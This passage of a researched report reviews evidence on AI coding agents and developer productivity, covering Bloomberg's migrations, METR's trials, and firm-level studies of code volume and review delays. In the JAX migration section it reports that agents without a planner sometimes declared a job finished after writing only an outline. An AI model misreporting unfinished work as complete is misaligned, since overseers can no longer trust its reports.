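Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how early mistakes show up. The C++ pipeline compiled each project and ran its tests before requesting review. A Python package can pass all the pipeline's checks with the wrong library inside and fail only when its owners run it, so the owners had to take that risk. The C++ projects were also much more alike, so a correction for one often worked for others, while the Python projects fell into 18 categories. The C++ campaign had other advantages, including an earlier start and a part-time engineer to help reviewers, and two campaigns are too few to separate these effects.

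Most of the pull requests got no decision because the work wasn't urgent and the owners had other priorities. Owners rejected a Python change in 51 projects, but in 34 of those they later did the migration themselves, and 14 of them reused most of the pipeline's work. Bloomberg's team estimates that the 729 merged changes saved well over a thousand person-days, but that figure doesn't subtract the time spent building the pipelines or reviewing unmerged changes.

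Public projects also merge coding agents' work more often when the task is structured. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, found that projects merged 84% of changes to documentation, 79% of changes to automated-testing setups and 74% of changes to build files, compared with 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a similar pattern, though the differences narrowed as projects matured. But merge rates are an imperfect measure of quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and found signs of a technical failure in only 36%. Others were duplicates or had gone inactive, and a third had no visible reason for rejection.

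The type of task matters less than whether someone can define it as a repeated pattern. Performance improvements had the lowest merge rate in the public data, but Google uses a tool that searches its code for known kinds of inefficiency and has a model write the repair. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports over 6,400 such changes, averaging about four lines each, with more than 99.5% working in production.

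Results also depend on the size of the migration. In the JAX migration, Nikolov and colleagues checked the system's output against lists of features that each finished model should have. The output included nearly 90% of the features for the two smallest models but only 62% for the two largest. Agents working without a separate planner did far worse on the large models, and sometimes reported the job as finished after writing only an outline of the code.

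Finally, a task has to recur often enough to justify setting up the automation. Bloomberg found that a group of about 20 or fewer projects didn't justify separate instructions and checks. Its experts estimated that a Python migration takes one to two days by hand, so 20 would take 20 to 40 days. At that campaign's merge rate, automation would complete only about two of the 20, saving two to four days before subtracting review time. For these small groups, Bloomberg has the model write a rough first draft, which the owners finish.

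## Individual speed: METR's trials with experienced developers

Google estimated that AI had halved the time its migrations took, but it had no control group. Early randomized trials of AI coding tools also found large gains. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, however, experienced developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI, yet believed that it had saved them time. METR's second trial, with newer tools, suggests that AI did save time, but METR considers the result unreliable because so many developers were unwilling to work without AI.

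### What earlier trials had found

The early trials tested tools that suggest code as a programmer types, such as GitHub Copilot. In 2023 Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Cui and colleagues ran three larger experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives their combined result as 26% more completed tasks across 4,867 developers. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers accounted for most of that gain, and senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all.

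Both studies used models weaker than GPT-4, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They also had weaknesses that METR tried to avoid in its trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of code in the models' training data. Cui and colleagues studied real work but measured output in pull requests, which can be misleading. Of the six earlier studies that Becker and colleagues list, three used artificial tasks fixed in advance and three measured real work by counting output.

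### The first trial

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old and averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed for that job. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They reported how long each job took, including any changes that reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

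The developers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. Jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The raw difference was 34%, but the coin flips had assigned slightly harder jobs to the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this. The correction is reasonable because the developers made their forecasts before they knew which jobs would allow AI.

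The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists whom METR asked predicted a 39% cut on average, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Even after the trial, in which AI slowed them down, the developers estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

If a job takes 100 minutes without AI, the developer expects it to take 76 minutes with AI. It takes 119 minutes, but the developer remembers it as taking 80.

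The developers may have misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI more than how long it took with AI. They had reported how long each job took, so they had some idea of the 119 minutes. A developer who remembered that figure correctly and believed AI had saved 20% of the time would have to think the job would have taken about 149 minutes by hand. The developers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longer, whether or not they used AI, but they misjudged how much difference AI would make.

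### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They drew on interviews, surveys, screen recordings and comparisons between small groups of tasks, and they caution that this evidence is only suggestive.

AI often produced code that the developers could not use. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and over half of them said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all its changes and wrote the solution by hand. In the recordings, developers using AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle slightly more often. AI reduced the share of time they spent writing code and looking things up, but not by enough to offset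 the time these other activities took.

The developers were also fast without help. By the break-even rule, half an hour of briefing and checking saves time on average on a one-hour job only if the AI succeeds more than half the time. For a newcomer who would need three hours, the AI has to succeed more than one time in six, provided that the newcomer can check the work just as quickly. The trial's results fit this reasoning, because AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of job they knew best. It could help a great deal on unfamiliar work. One developer, who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points when someone saves changes to a project), thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

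Developers also said that AI did worse in large, complicated codebases, where it sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file. The AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer, for example, knew that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions, but found this sort of thing very hard to explain to a model.

The last explanation is the developers' optimism. AI use was optional, so they could have stopped if they had noticed it was slowing them down. They kept using it because they believed it was saving them time.

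Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, has described what this was like. He maintains jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript, and he completed nine jobs with AI and ten without. On some of the AI jobs, the agent had to write many similar tests, which seems like ideal work for a junior assistant. It did not follow the project's conventions, even though neighboring folders contained plenty of examples. After he improved the prompt, it would write three or four good tests in a row and then go badly wrong, and he had to start a new session. On another job, Gemini kept adding a constant that did not exist in the web standard he was implementing.

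Denicola found some repetitive jobs more engaging with AI, because he could make a game of getting the agent to do as much as possible. He did not think they went faster. Without AI, he simply wrote the code himself, in a project he knew well. Other participants said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. The trial measured only time, and a tool that makes work slower but less tiring may still be worth having.

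### How far the first result reaches

Nearly all the developers had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor, so inexperience with the tool may explain the slowdown. However, METR gave them basic training, and those who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others. Excluding each developer's first tasks with AI, up to eight of them, also made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. This could mean that the tool takes a long time to master or that this developer had become slower without it, but one person is too few to tell. Denicola had little experience of coding agents but doubts that this mattered much, because he found Cursor's agent easy to learn.

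Inexperience seems to have mattered more in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a two-day test with professional developers. The researchers call it a major factor. By the second day, code written with the agent had moved closer to code written without AI in quality and readability, but it still worked less well. Work done with the agent was at least as good as unaided work on both days for only one task, generating matrices of robot movements. That task was highly repetitive, and the developers already knew which movements they wanted.

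Developers may also have taken longer with AI because they did more work on each task. METR's participants wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although the difference could be due to chance. If the extra code included useful tests or features, some of the extra time was well spent. But the developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, whereas we would expect them to slow down more if extra work caused the slowdown.

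The developers also knew that METR was studying their use of AI, and several said they had sometimes used it more than was productive. Those who had experimented with it or used it as much as possible slowed down more than those who had used it normally, but these groups were too small to show a clear effect.

None of this is a strong reason to think the developers were really faster. It is less clear how far the result applies to anyone else. The trial had only 16 developers, all experts on mature projects with high standards, and the confidence interval includes slowdowns as small as 2%. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to most software developers, and say it is compatible with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

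The tools were also about to change. Claude Code was first released, as a preview, in the month the trial began. Denicola expects the largest gains from running several agents at once, but the trial had him work on one job at a time. If he repeated his nine AI jobs, he would write detailed instructions for all of them and start nine agents in parallel. An agent stuck on a trivial error for half an hour would then matter little, because he would be reviewing the others' code.

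### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial's data cover 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | A 100-minute task takes |
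|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. The estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a saving in less than a year, but their interval overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial. Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, so the two estimates also cover different groups.

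METR's more serious reason for calling the data unreliable is that the trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and more and more developers refused to take part. A pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 also gave them less reason to accept.

The developers who did join could choose which tasks to submit. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that an agent could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because it would be painful to be randomly assigned to do them without AI.

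Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts six of them to 96 minutes and the other four to 40, reducing the total from 1,000 minutes to 736, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the trial, it will measure a saving of only 4%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it covers only the tasks the developer submits.

Some developers also dropped tasks after the coin flip, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others said that the quality of their code, or how much they documented and tested it, differed between the two conditions, so the comparison was not always between equivalent work.

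METR also says that some developers found it hard to report their time when they used agents. Suppose a developer spends five minutes briefing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes, then spends ten minutes checking the result. The task has taken 15 minutes of the developer's attention but 55 minutes by the clock. Developers who counted all 55 minutes would make AI look much slower than those who counted only the 15.

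METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, partly because of participants' reports. It also thinks the trial probably underestimates the time saved. The selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the missing developers may include the heaviest users of AI. METR therefore treats the trial as very weak evidence of how large the improvement is.

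Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns that social media posts present the 18% as a newly established productivity gain. The figure applies to ten people, and METR does not endorse it as a measure of AI's effect on developers in general.

### Faster work and more valuable work

AI changes which tasks people choose to do, so even a perfect measurement of speed would not show how much more useful work they get done. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures: the speedup on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. If people divide their time sensibly, the increase in value should lie between the two speedups.

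METR gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Each document and each pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer still divides the day equally between the two.

- The old day's work was four documents and four pull requests. It took eight hours and now takes six, a gain of 33%.
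- The new day's work is four documents and eight pull requests. It takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The three measures differ more as AI gets better at one kind of task. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. People report the last figure when asked how long today's work would have taken without AI. It answers that question accurately, but it includes work that nobody would have done by hand. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick.

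Such work may explain why the 349 technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported a larger gain in speed (threefold) than in value (1.4- to 2-fold).

Even the lower figures may be too high. Looking back, the survey's median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was under way that month, found that developers were slower with AI. The two results don't directly conflict, since most respondents were not software engineers and value is not the same as speed. But METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between developers' beliefs and the measured results, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made them more accurate. Their estimates may also be lower because their work benefits less from AI or because they overreacted to METR's earlier findings.

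The survey suggests that people value the tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, because the answers varied enormously and some people named more than their whole salary.

Many technical workers also spend much of their time on things other than code. METR (2026) asks how much more research value a researcher creates by producing eight times as much code, and starts with the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula. In this model, the eightfold increase multiplies value by 8 raised to the power of code's share in the work. If that share is a half, the research becomes 2.8 times as valuable, and if it is a quarter, only 1.7 times. A developer's gains may also fail to reach the company, as Chen and Stratton found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026).

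### Estimating speed from transcripts

METR has also tried to estimate how much time AI saves by studying transcripts of its use, which doesn't require anyone to work without it. It collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. A language model used a condensed version of each transcript to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR then divided this estimate by the time the staff had spent, which it measured by counting each ten-minute period in which a person typed at least one message.

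The results ranged from about 1.5 times as fast for one person to about 13 times for another. METR calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the true gain, for several reasons:

- The staff used Claude Code for some things they would not otherwise have done. When one person's pull requests were checked for this, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.
- The model usually gave longer estimates than people did. On 34 transcripts that staff had also estimated, it was typically within a factor of two or three. If it doubled the true time, the top figure would fall from 13 to 6.5.
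- The estimates assume a general software engineer, but people mostly do work they specialize in and would have finished sooner.
- The transcripts leave out the rest of the working day.

The last point makes a large difference. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours with AI at four times the normal speed and spends four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times. But if the researcher used to spend four hours coding and four in meetings, AI cuts that day from eight hours to five, a speedup of 1.6 times.

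METR's method of counting time probably raises the figures too. A person who reads an agent's code for 20 minutes without typing may add nothing to the recorded time, although this checking is a large part of a supervisor's work.

The person with the highest figure ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. METR takes this as a sign that trials in which people do one task at a time may underestimate what AI can do. METR can't tell whether running more agents caused the higher figure, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

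Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken without AI, and Epoch AI added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of these days. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that was only two days out of 101. The third quarter of 2025 is a more reliable baseline because it covers 422 days, of which 0.7% exceeded 24 hours.

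The trend in Epoch AI's figures is more convincing than their absolute size. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, but the models ranked the pull requests by size in largely the same order. Epoch AI also describes its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

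### The wider literature and a new kind of trial

METR's trials are unusual in comparing what developers believed with what happened. The systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 45 papers on AI coding assistants. It collected 167 results from the 27 papers that were explicitly about productivity. About 63% of these results were positive, 23% neutral and 10% negative, and the rest were mixed.

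The results were more favorable when researchers relied on people's impressions:

| Type of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' perceptions | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Objective measures | 55% | 30% | 14% |

The way researchers reported their findings mattered even more. When they described only a general tendency, 81% of the results were positive, compared with 54% when they ran a statistical test. Some questionnaires also make it almost impossible to report a negative effect. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean that the tool made no difference or that it made them less productive.

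The review cannot provide an estimate of the average gain because the studies measure too many different things. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 measures across the 45 papers, while a typical paper used about five. Even "time to complete a task" could mean a stopwatch reading or a score on a questionnaire. Counting results by direction also gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one, and several results could come from the same paper. The difference between perceptions and objective measures is consistent with METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains, but some of it could be because the two kinds of study look at different outcomes.

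The review does find some agreement about who benefits. Junior developers seem to gain more, while the results for senior developers conflict. Experience with the tools mostly helps, and gains tend to shrink as tasks become more complex. But researchers have paid little attention to these conditions. The papers discuss 44 factors that might change the results, and 21 of these appear only in METR's first trial.

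One recent survey hints that developers' time is shifting from writing code to checking it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time, and 69% said on both occasions that they spent less time overall on six common development tasks. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of the six tasks that did not take less time according to the average answer. Some developers said they had become less cautious about checking, while others said checking took more and more of their time. Like METR's participants, they were judging their own speed.

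*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, which METR published on November 30, 2026, avoids the main problem with METR's second trial. Everyone used AI, so nobody had to accept working without it. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back the jobs that suited AI best.

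People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of people using Opus 4.6, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task that suits an agent well, because the agent can time the script after every change. The 1.8 also compares only the two models. To measure how much time either saves over working by hand, METR would still need people willing to do the task without AI.

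## Whole firms: more code and slower review at 718 companies

METR's trials timed individual developers on individual jobs. For a firm to benefit, the code also has to pass review and testing and reach customers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton followed work through these stages at 718 firms. After adopting AI agents, the firms wrote 30% more lines of code, but Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in completed work. In their November 2026 revision, which includes newer agents, firms wrote 44% more code and completed about 14% more work.

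### How the study compares firms

The data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of the study covers about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes on GitHub, calendar entries, and tasks in Jira, a program that teams use to track their work. Jellyfish also records the use of the AI tools GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Chen and Stratton estimate the effects of agents separately from those of assistants, which suggest code or answer questions while a programmer works.

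The study uses a staggered form of difference-in-differences, in which late adopters serve as a comparison group for early ones. For example, a firm that adopted agents in July 2025 can be compared with one that adopted them in January 2026, but only for the months in between, because after that both firms have agents. Chen and Stratton combine many such comparisons and also compare adopters with firms that had not adopted agents at all.

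The method still assumes that early adopters and the other firms would have followed similar paths without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts depends largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which plausibly has little to do with how fast it is growing. The assumption would fail if firms adopted agents as part of wider changes, for instance under a new head of engineering.

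The study also gives each firm one adoption date, although some of the firm's developers may never use the tools. If half the developers use agents and write 60% more code, the firm's average rises by only 30%. Chen and Stratton think this is probably why their estimates are lower than those in many other studies.

### More code, but much less extra finished work

*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes the revised study, which has 445 million events from 655 firms and runs to August 2026. *Produktivität mit KI* (Software Architektur im Stream, 2026), a German podcast episode about the study, reports the same number of firms and 720,542 developers. The table shows the estimated change after a firm adopts each type of tool.

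| Measure | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% | +44% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% | – |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Not significant | Not significant | +13.7% (borderline) |

For assistants, only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

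A Jira issue is a single piece of work, such as a bug fix, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use. Chen and Stratton also counted completed "epics", which are whole projects or features, and again found no significant increase. Because teams might have finished the same number of issues but made each one bigger, they also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no evidence that the average predicted time had changed.

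The August version ruled out an increase of more than 12% in completed work after firms adopted agents, but the estimate in the November revision is 13.7%. Both results could be right, because the revision adds five months of data and covers a different set of firms. The 12% limit describes what firms achieved up to March 2026, not the most that agents can do. Even in the revision, completed work rose less than a third as much as lines of code.

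The August version finds no significant effect of AI on employment. For agents, it rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, measured from LinkedIn, and of more than 13.8% in its engineering workforce, measured by the number of active workers on Jellyfish. The limit for engineers is loose enough that a company of 1,000 people, 200 of them engineers, could lose 27 engineers without exceeding either limit.

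### How review changed

The average time between submitting and merging a pull request rose by 49%, reviewers left 35% more comments on each one, and they asked for changes nearly twice as often, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica's report on the August version. The share of pull requests with changes requested rose from 13% before adoption to 25% after, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article.

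At a hypothetical firm that received 100 pull requests a week before using agents, reviewers asked for changes on 13 and accepted 87 as they were. With agents, the firm receives 123 and reviewers ask for changes on about 31. The other 92 need no changes, which is only 6% more than before.

The backlog also grows. If 100 pull requests used to arrive each week and each spent a week in review, 100 would be open at any time. Now 123 arrive each week and stay open for about a week and a half, so roughly 183 are open. Developers have to keep track of this unfinished work and return to old code when the comments arrive.

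The rise in comments is weaker evidence of extra work for people, because AI tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and AI wrote none before, people wrote only about 4% more comments per pull request.

The November version shows a similar slowdown. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, according to Woodruff. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review then took 58.5% longer.

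### How slower review can cancel faster writing

Suppose a job takes 10 hours of writing, 6 hours of review and 14 hours of other work, such as planning and testing. If we treat 30% more code as 30% faster writing, the writing takes 10 / 1.3 = 7.7 hours. Review takes 49% longer, or 8.9 hours. The last column shows the same calculation with the November figures.

| Stage | Before agents | August figures | November figures |
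|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10 hours | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Review | 6 hours | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Other work | 14 hours | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 30 hours | 30.6 | 30.3 |

The job takes slightly longer than before, although the writing is much faster. If review had stayed at six hours, the August total would have been 27.7 hours, a saving of just under 8%. Writing is only a third of the job, so even a large gain in writing speed has a limited effect on the total. The saving disappears once review takes about 38% longer.

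The hours in this example are invented, and a firm where review was a smaller part of the work would still save time. The 49% measures how long a pull request stays open, including nights, weekends and other time when nobody is looking at it. Developers can start another job while they wait, so the example is a better guide to how long a job takes to finish than to how many jobs a firm completes in a month.

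The revised study also estimates labor, which is a closer measure of the effort that review takes. Woodruff reports that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. In the example, that means 2.3 fewer hours of coding and 2.6 more hours of review. But these are totals for a firm that was also completing about 14% more work, so each finished job would have needed somewhat less labor than before.

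### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines how Microsoft engineers took up Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that run in a terminal, in early 2026. Engineers who adopted the agents got 24% more pull requests through review and merged than they otherwise would have. They had already used Copilot in their code editors for several years, so the 24% is a gain on top of whatever Copilot in the editor provided.

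The main comparison followed active engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5. To estimate how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without the agents, the researchers randomly divided a sample of engineers who had never used them into ten groups. They fitted a statistical model to 461 days of earlier data to relate the adopters' output to that of the groups, then applied it to the groups' output over the next 115 days. The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the model predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

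The researchers also tested the method by pretending that the rollout had happened in October 2025. The method should then have found no effect, and it estimated −1.1%. This makes it less likely that the adopters were already on a faster path, but the test's interval ran from −10.6% to +8.6%, so a moderate bias is still possible.

The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a drop small enough to be due to chance. An earlier study of open-source projects using Cursor found that the gain disappeared within three months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues think the effects of agents may last longer than those of the older editor-based tools.

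They also compared each engineer's output in different weeks. Compared with weeks when they didn't use an agent, engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days and 50.1% more when they used one on at least five days. The agents may not have caused the difference, because an engineer with a week full of meetings has little reason to open one and little code to merge. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat this result as an association. All three work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools.

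The main estimate may be too high if adopters gave their colleagues more code to review. For example, the agents might raise adopters' output from 100 to 120, while the extra reviewing cuts the output of engineers who don't use them from 100 to 97. The model assumes that adopters' output would have fallen to 97 too without the agents, so it would estimate a gain of about 24% when the true gain is 20%.

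Microsoft's 24% is close to Chen and Stratton's 23%, although one counts merged pull requests and the other counts submissions. The two studies don't conflict, because Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure how many features or projects the extra pull requests completed. In a survey of attendees at an internal event on agents, some engineers said they now took on work they would previously have skipped. One had split a huge test project into five files, which could be worthwhile but isn't something customers would see as a new feature.

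Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang followed public software projects through to release. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Developers also released more apps in popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Quartz (2026) notes that the study leaves out companies' internal software, and that some of the code may still be on its way to release. The 30% rise in releases is a real gain, but measuring it by coding activity would make it look up to six times as large.

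### Code quality after adoption

More code can also mean more maintenance later. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that had started accepting code from agents with similar projects that had not. It dated adoption from the first pull request written by an agent, and separated projects that had previously used an AI code editor, such as Cursor, from those with no sign of one.

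| Change after adopting agents | No AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Automated quality warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

The warnings come from software that scans code for likely bugs and bad practices without running it. The complexity score rises when code has more branches and loops nested inside one another, which makes it harder to follow. The researchers adjusted for the size of each project, so larger codebases alone should not explain the increases.

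Projects that already used an AI editor gained almost no speed from agents, and their code became more complex. The agents may not have caused this, because complexity was already higher than expected two months before adoption, so these projects may have differed from the comparison group in some other way. Their rise in warnings was also not statistically significant. The evidence is better for the other projects, where agents seem to have sped up development and made the code harder to maintain.

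Firms in Chen and Stratton's data had no significant increase in bug reports per developer, according to Woodruff. One reason for the difference could be that commercial reviewers send poor code back before it does any harm. Complex code can also work well until someone needs to change it, perhaps years later. Bug reports don't measure how severe a failure is, and the study has no data on outages.

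In a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people by DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, 90% used AI and over 80% said it made them more productive, according to Scientific American. The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that DORA linked AI adoption to higher delivery throughput, meaning teams released more changes to users. DORA also linked it to greater instability, meaning more releases failed or needed urgent repair.

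The throughput finding is more favorable than Chen and Stratton's August result. However, a survey relies on what people report about their own teams, and it can't easily separate the effect of AI from other differences between teams that use it heavily and teams that don't. Enthusiasm for AI is a less likely explanation for the link with instability, since people who like a tool have little reason to exaggerate its problems.

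### Whether senior developers carry the load

Reviewing code often requires experience, so more review could take up the time of the employees who are hardest to replace. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and that this person could look at the junior's work about once a week. On such a team, an agent that lets the junior write code twice as fast mostly lengthens the queue for review.

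Scientific American also reports that low-quality AI submissions take up core developers' time on some open-source projects. A principal-level developer at Microsoft said that coding assignments often needed 5 to 10 clarifying prompts and several more about errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, but the developer could review other people's pull requests or attend meetings in the meantime.

These are individual accounts, and none measures how review is divided between junior and senior staff. After firms adopted agents, the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%, so firms were spreading some of the work among more people. But 82.8% of reviews in the revised study came from someone who already knew the code, and new staff of any seniority need time to learn it.

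Review has not slowed down everywhere. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 open-source developers before and after their projects began using agents, and found that reviews became faster and less detailed. Reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents, so the agents probably weren't the cause. The 669 developers also wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer and did somewhat more testing, which could both help reviewers.

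### Why finished work has risen so little

Agents may write worse code, or more code than reviewers can read, and either would slow review. Extra reviewers can clear a large volume of good code, but poor code requires better agents or more checking before anyone submits it.

Volume alone could account for the longer delays. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer who is busy 60% of the time, each pull request takes about 53% longer to get through when the number of pull requests rises by 23%. The reviewer is then busy 74% of the time, so a new pull request is more likely to find others waiting. The 53% increase is close to the 49% in the August version, even though the model assumes that each review takes as much work as before.

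Reviewers also asked for changes nearly twice as often, which a longer queue doesn't explain. Pull requests had not grown significantly larger, according to Pipeline Mag, so the increase wasn't just due to more code in each one. This suggests that the code was worse on average, or that reviewers had become stricter. The junior engineer's company, for example, had started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated changes caused outages. However, in an earlier blog post about a preliminary version of the study, with 500 companies, Jellyfish reported that quality did not seem to be suffering.

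The steady number of bug reports fits either explanation. Woodruff had previously argued that most teams approve AI code without proper review, but changed his mind after reading the revised study. He now thinks that reviewers are catching the extra faults, and that this slows review. He adds that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, so other firms may be catching fewer faults. Experiments can show better than company averages whether individual reviewers become less careful.

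Firms have also had little time to adapt. They have begun to do so by shifting labor from coding to review, but although about 80% of the firms had adopted an AI review tool by March 2026, these tools took part in reviewing only 10.8% of pull requests. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, and finds that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it. Anthropic's customers are not a neutral sample, but their accounts suggest that some gains arrive only after a firm has changed how it works. Reduced hiring could also take years to show up in employment totals.

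The figures may leave out some of the gain. Jira counts only the work that teams enter in it, so a useful internal tool that a developer builds with an agent may never be counted. It also counts every issue equally, whatever its value to the firm. But better measures of value might not show a larger gain. In Demirer and colleagues' study, the extra apps did not bring a matching rise in downloads, which suggests that people had little interest in many of them.

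The evidence best supports a combination of more code and more faults per pull request, with firms still adjusting to both. Missing value probably matters too, but it can't explain why review became slower. Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Neither number is a reliable forecast, because small errors in the assumed rates build up over five years, but the gap between them indicates how much output firms could gain from faster review.

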